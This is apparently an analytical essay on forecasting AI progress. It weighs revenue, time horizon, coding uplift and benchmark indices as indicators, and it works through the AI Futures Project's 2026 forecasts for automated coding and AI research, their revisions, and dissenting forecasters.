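Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. Customers don't keep paying for a model just because it scores well on tests. Revenue also has a modest causal role, since it pays for more compute. Carollo and colleagues find that AI developers already account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output.

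The growth rate of total revenue can rise even if no company grows faster. Todd estimates that OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Suppose a company with revenue of 9 grows 3.5-fold every year and a company with revenue of 1 grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, because the faster-growing company becomes a larger part of the total. This effect could explain part of the acceleration that Todd found across the industry between 2024 and 2026.

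Anthropic's revenue did grow much faster for a while, tripling in the first quarter of 2026, an annualised rate of 81-fold. Todd doubted that this could last, because there wasn't enough compute to serve so many customers. Revenue can therefore stop growing while models continue to improve. Revenue also wouldn't reveal the most worrying case, in which a company keeps its best model for its own research and sells a weaker one.

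Kokotajlo thought the stock-market value of leading AI developers was a significantly better proxy than GDP. Share prices respond to expected profits, so they can move years before output does. But investors base their expectations on benchmarks, revenue and statements about research speedup, so share prices partly reflect information a forecaster already has.

### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

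The AI Futures Project has used several of these indicators to forecast the same milestone, which makes them easier to compare. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) used the time horizon as its main evidence. Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. New models had kept to the fast trend, and he cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.

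He also lowered his estimate of the 80 per cent time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one year, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his new doubling time. Roughly a third of the change in his forecast could therefore have come from a judgement about what the milestone requires.

In August 2026 the forecasters addressed this weakness by adding two more ways to anchor their model:

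- Time horizon, extrapolated to the level that an Automated Coder would need.
- Coding uplift, extrapolated in the same way.
- Revenue of the leading AI company, which had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Each forecaster weighted the three methods, and the combined forecast gave most weight to uplift. The forecasters thought the uplift from an Automated Coder would be much clearer than its time horizon or its developer's revenue, and they weren't sure that any finite time horizon corresponds to the milestone. They also expected uplift minus 1 to grow more steadily, whereas people disagree strongly about how much the growth of the time horizon will speed up. They accepted that the time horizon is easier to measure than uplift. Revenue measures coding ability less directly than either.

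The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that the gain over working without AI, uplift minus 1, doubles at regular intervals. If the current uplift is U, the milestone is at uplift M and the gain doubles every d months, then

months to the milestone = d × log₂((M − 1) ÷ (U − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a milestone at an uplift of 20. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so counting from August 2026, the milestone would arrive around May 2028. If the current uplift is 1.2 instead, the gain has to grow from 0.2 to 19. That takes 6.57 doublings, or about 33 months, and the milestone would arrive in the spring of 2029.

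| Uplift in August 2026 | Gain doubles every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 31 | 44 | 62 |
| 1.2 | 23 | 33 | 46 |
| 2 | 15 | 21 | 30 |
| 4 | 9 | 13 | 19 |

The rows cover most of the range in the evidence. Kokotajlo took 1.04 from METR's follow-up trial as roughly a lower bound, and Anthropic's staff reported 4 in the spring. He chose a longer doubling time than the surveys implied, partly in deference to colleagues who felt growth had been slower.

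The choice of milestone affects the forecast date much less for uplift than for the time horizon. The project's full model puts the milestone at an uplift of about 32 instead of 20, which adds less than four months. The starting uplift matters a lot more, and researchers have found it very hard to measure. With a doubling time of 5 months, changing the starting uplift from 1.04 to 4 moves the date by more than two and a half years.

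All three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo had guessed the inputs without working out the results beforehand, and he took the agreement as a reason for somewhat more confidence. But the same few people chose the inputs for every method, and all three methods feed into the same model of how fast capability grows, so an error in that model would move all three dates together. Because the estimates aren't independent, their agreement is only mildly reassuring.

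### The revision of November 2026

Less than three months later, METR's study implied that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Lifland and colleagues report that even their most aggressive model, with Kokotajlo's inputs, had put the chance of a speedup at least that large in November below 4 per cent. They moved their forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027 and gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028.

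They supported the new date with several extrapolations.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Recent growth in research taste continues in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Self-reported uplift keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's reported levels of automation keep rising | Late 2027 |
| Uplift gained per index point keeps rising | July or December 2027 |
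| Full model, keeping only runs with a speedup of 1.7 in November | February 2027 |

The latest date comes from extrapolating uplift, the indicator the project had given the most weight in August. Lifland and colleagues think a simple exponential may be too conservative for uplift, though they also suspect that staff exaggerate it. The earliest date comes from the full model. That date becomes later if the runs must also match a speedup of 1.2 in May, because most runs that reach 1.7 by November grow faster than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months.

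When a model gave a measured result less than a 4 per cent chance, something unlikely may have happened, the model may have been overconfident, or the measurement may be wrong. Suppose a forecaster fully trusted the August model and started with a 4 per cent chance that the speedup was at least 1.7. To raise that chance to 50 per cent, METR's findings would have to be 24 times as likely if the speedup was that large than if it was not. If they were only five times as likely, the chance would rise to about 17 per cent.

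METR's published evidence is too uncertain to clearly justify a factor of 24. Lifland and colleagues mostly concluded that their model had been wrong, which is reasonable given how many of its inputs are uncertain. They looked for the faulty assumption but couldn't reach a strong conclusion, so the new forecasts rely on a model with an unidentified error.

The record before August wasn't good either. In 2025 the project published AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which AI research becomes fully automated during 2027. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75 per cent. Uplift was far behind the other measures, at 17 per cent of what they had predicted. Revenue was at 80 per cent and later exceeded the prediction. In November they put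 the AI-driven speedup five months ahead of the scenario.

Changes in measurement explain part of that reversal. The forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began, which made later growth look slow. The November figure also comes from the pace of progress at one company, not from estimates of uplift. But a forecaster who had followed research speedup through 2026 would still have received opposite signals within nine months, while the revenue forecast was much more accurate. Research speedup influenced forecasts more than the other indicators did, and it was harder to predict.

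### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra's naive extrapolation to superintelligence within a year goes further than the forecasts of Lifland and colleagues. It depends on the acceleration compounding rather than progress settling at twice its old pace.

An example shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose progress now runs at twice its old pace, and every two years' worth of progress at the old pace doubles the pace again. The next twelve months would bring about 3.4 years' worth of progress and end with the pace at 6.5 times the old one. Taken literally, the equation gives unlimited progress after about 17 months. If the pace instead stayed at twice the old one, each of the next two years would bring two years' worth of progress.

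Her reading of the present also assumes that the index measures real progress, that AI causes most of the acceleration, that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, and that experiment compute has stayed on its old trend.

Davidson's toy model also gives superintelligence in around a year, according to Lifland and colleagues, but only if better software alone can sustain an explosion. The estimates of r are too uncertain to assume that it can.

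### Forecasters who disagree

Tadepalli (2026), *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, is the most detailed dissent. He largely endorsed METR's findings when they appeared but later grew less comfortable with that view. He mainly argues that a very large researcher uplift has consequences few researchers would accept.

In Tadepalli's earlier analysis, an uplift of 7 from AI made overall progress about 1.6 times as fast. He now works out what a company should be willing to give up to keep AI that provides this uplift. With Greenblatt's weights, it would rather lose 91 per cent of its experiment compute than its best models. If extra researchers add as little as Greenblatt assumes, it would also rather dismiss 98 per cent of its research staff than lose those models. Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic's researchers would reject both trades.

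OpenAI has asked its researchers a similar question. The median researcher said they would give up 30 per cent of the team's compute, or 40 per cent of its headcount, to use the best current models instead of GPT-5.2. Both answers correspond to an uplift of about 1.3, which would make overall progress only about 1.1 times as fast.

OpenAI's question compared new models with an older model, GPT-5.2, rather than with no AI, so the comparison is slightly unfair to the higher estimates. If GPT-5.2 already made researchers 1.5 times as fast, the total uplift would be about 2. A total of 7 would require an uplift of more than 5 from GPT-5.2 alone, so the answers are still hard to reconcile with Anthropic's informal reports of 12. Tadepalli expects the true figure to be above 1.3, but not by that much. He also suspects that asking for a multiple encourages large answers, since few people would say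 AI had made them 1,100 per cent more productive.

Experiment compute could account for much of the gap. Tadepalli calculates that doubling it relative to its trend would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. He expects that experiment compute contributed about as much as AI to Anthropic's acceleration.

His other evidence comes from Google DeepMind, which many observers, including Tadepalli, had stopped counting among the leading developers. Its Gemini 4 models closed much of the gap in public benchmark scores in six months. If better internal models were the decisive advantage in research, a company with weaker ones should have fallen further behind. The evidence is suggestive at best, because DeepMind may have had more compute or learned from its competitors, and its internal models may still be weaker. The test is worth repeating because a feedback loop strong enough to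 matter should eventually widen the gap between leaders and followers.

Even if people fully agreed about AI research, they could still disagree about when superintelligence will arrive. Tadepalli notes that METR's study contains no evidence about the step from AI that excels at AI research to AI that excels at everything else, and that people with long timelines mostly doubt that step.

Mowshowitz's view is closer to the AI Futures Project's. He gives a little under even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Without a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. The difference between his forecast and that of Lifland and colleagues is small compared with the uncertainty in the evidence behind either forecast.

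### Dependence on benchmarks

Mowshowitz also asks why a particular set of points on the AECI graph changed so many minds. The question raises a problem for anyone who ranks research speedup above benchmarks, because the most objective evidence for the speedup is the slope of AECI, which is itself a combination of benchmarks. Saturation or tuning that distorts the scores will therefore also distort the measured pace of progress.

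Whether progress appears to have accelerated can depend on the choice of benchmarks. In the spring, outside estimates put Claude Mythos Preview on trend on Epoch AI's index, but on Anthropic's index it represented about six months of progress in two months. Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks, and he preferred it because those skills matter most for the feedback loop. However, analysts had derived the outside estimates by converting Anthropic's own scores to Epoch AI's scale, so the disagreement may have come as much from the conversion as from the model.

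Some of the November revision didn't depend on research speedup. The first method in the table of extrapolations continues the recent faster trend in a straight line, with no further acceleration from automation, and still gives a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. A forecaster who had seen Anthropic's internal scores but knew nothing about researcher uplift could have made much of the same revision.

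Surveys, trials and most work records don't depend on benchmarks in this way, but they require uncertain conversions. Records of compute efficiency do depend on benchmarks, because they show how much compute a model needs to reach a fixed score. Any measure of how fast AI is improving needs a standard for what counts as better, and at present that standard is nearly always a set of tests.

Revenue could provide a partial check on the acceleration. If revenue kept growing tenfold for every 15 index points, and the same relation held for AECI, a rise of 29 points a year would correspond to 86-fold growth. When they made their August forecast, the forecasters expected Anthropic's revenue growth to slow to between fivefold and sevenfold a year. Slower growth wouldn't refute the acceleration, because unreleased models earn nothing and a shortage of chips limits sales. Very fast growth after Anthropic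 released those models would be better evidence that the index had measured something customers value.

Research speedup is most useful alongside benchmark scores for explaining why their trend has steepened, because the cause affects whether the faster improvement is likely to last. Scores alone are not enough to identify the cause, and METR's reasons for attributing most of the steepening to AI are still redacted.
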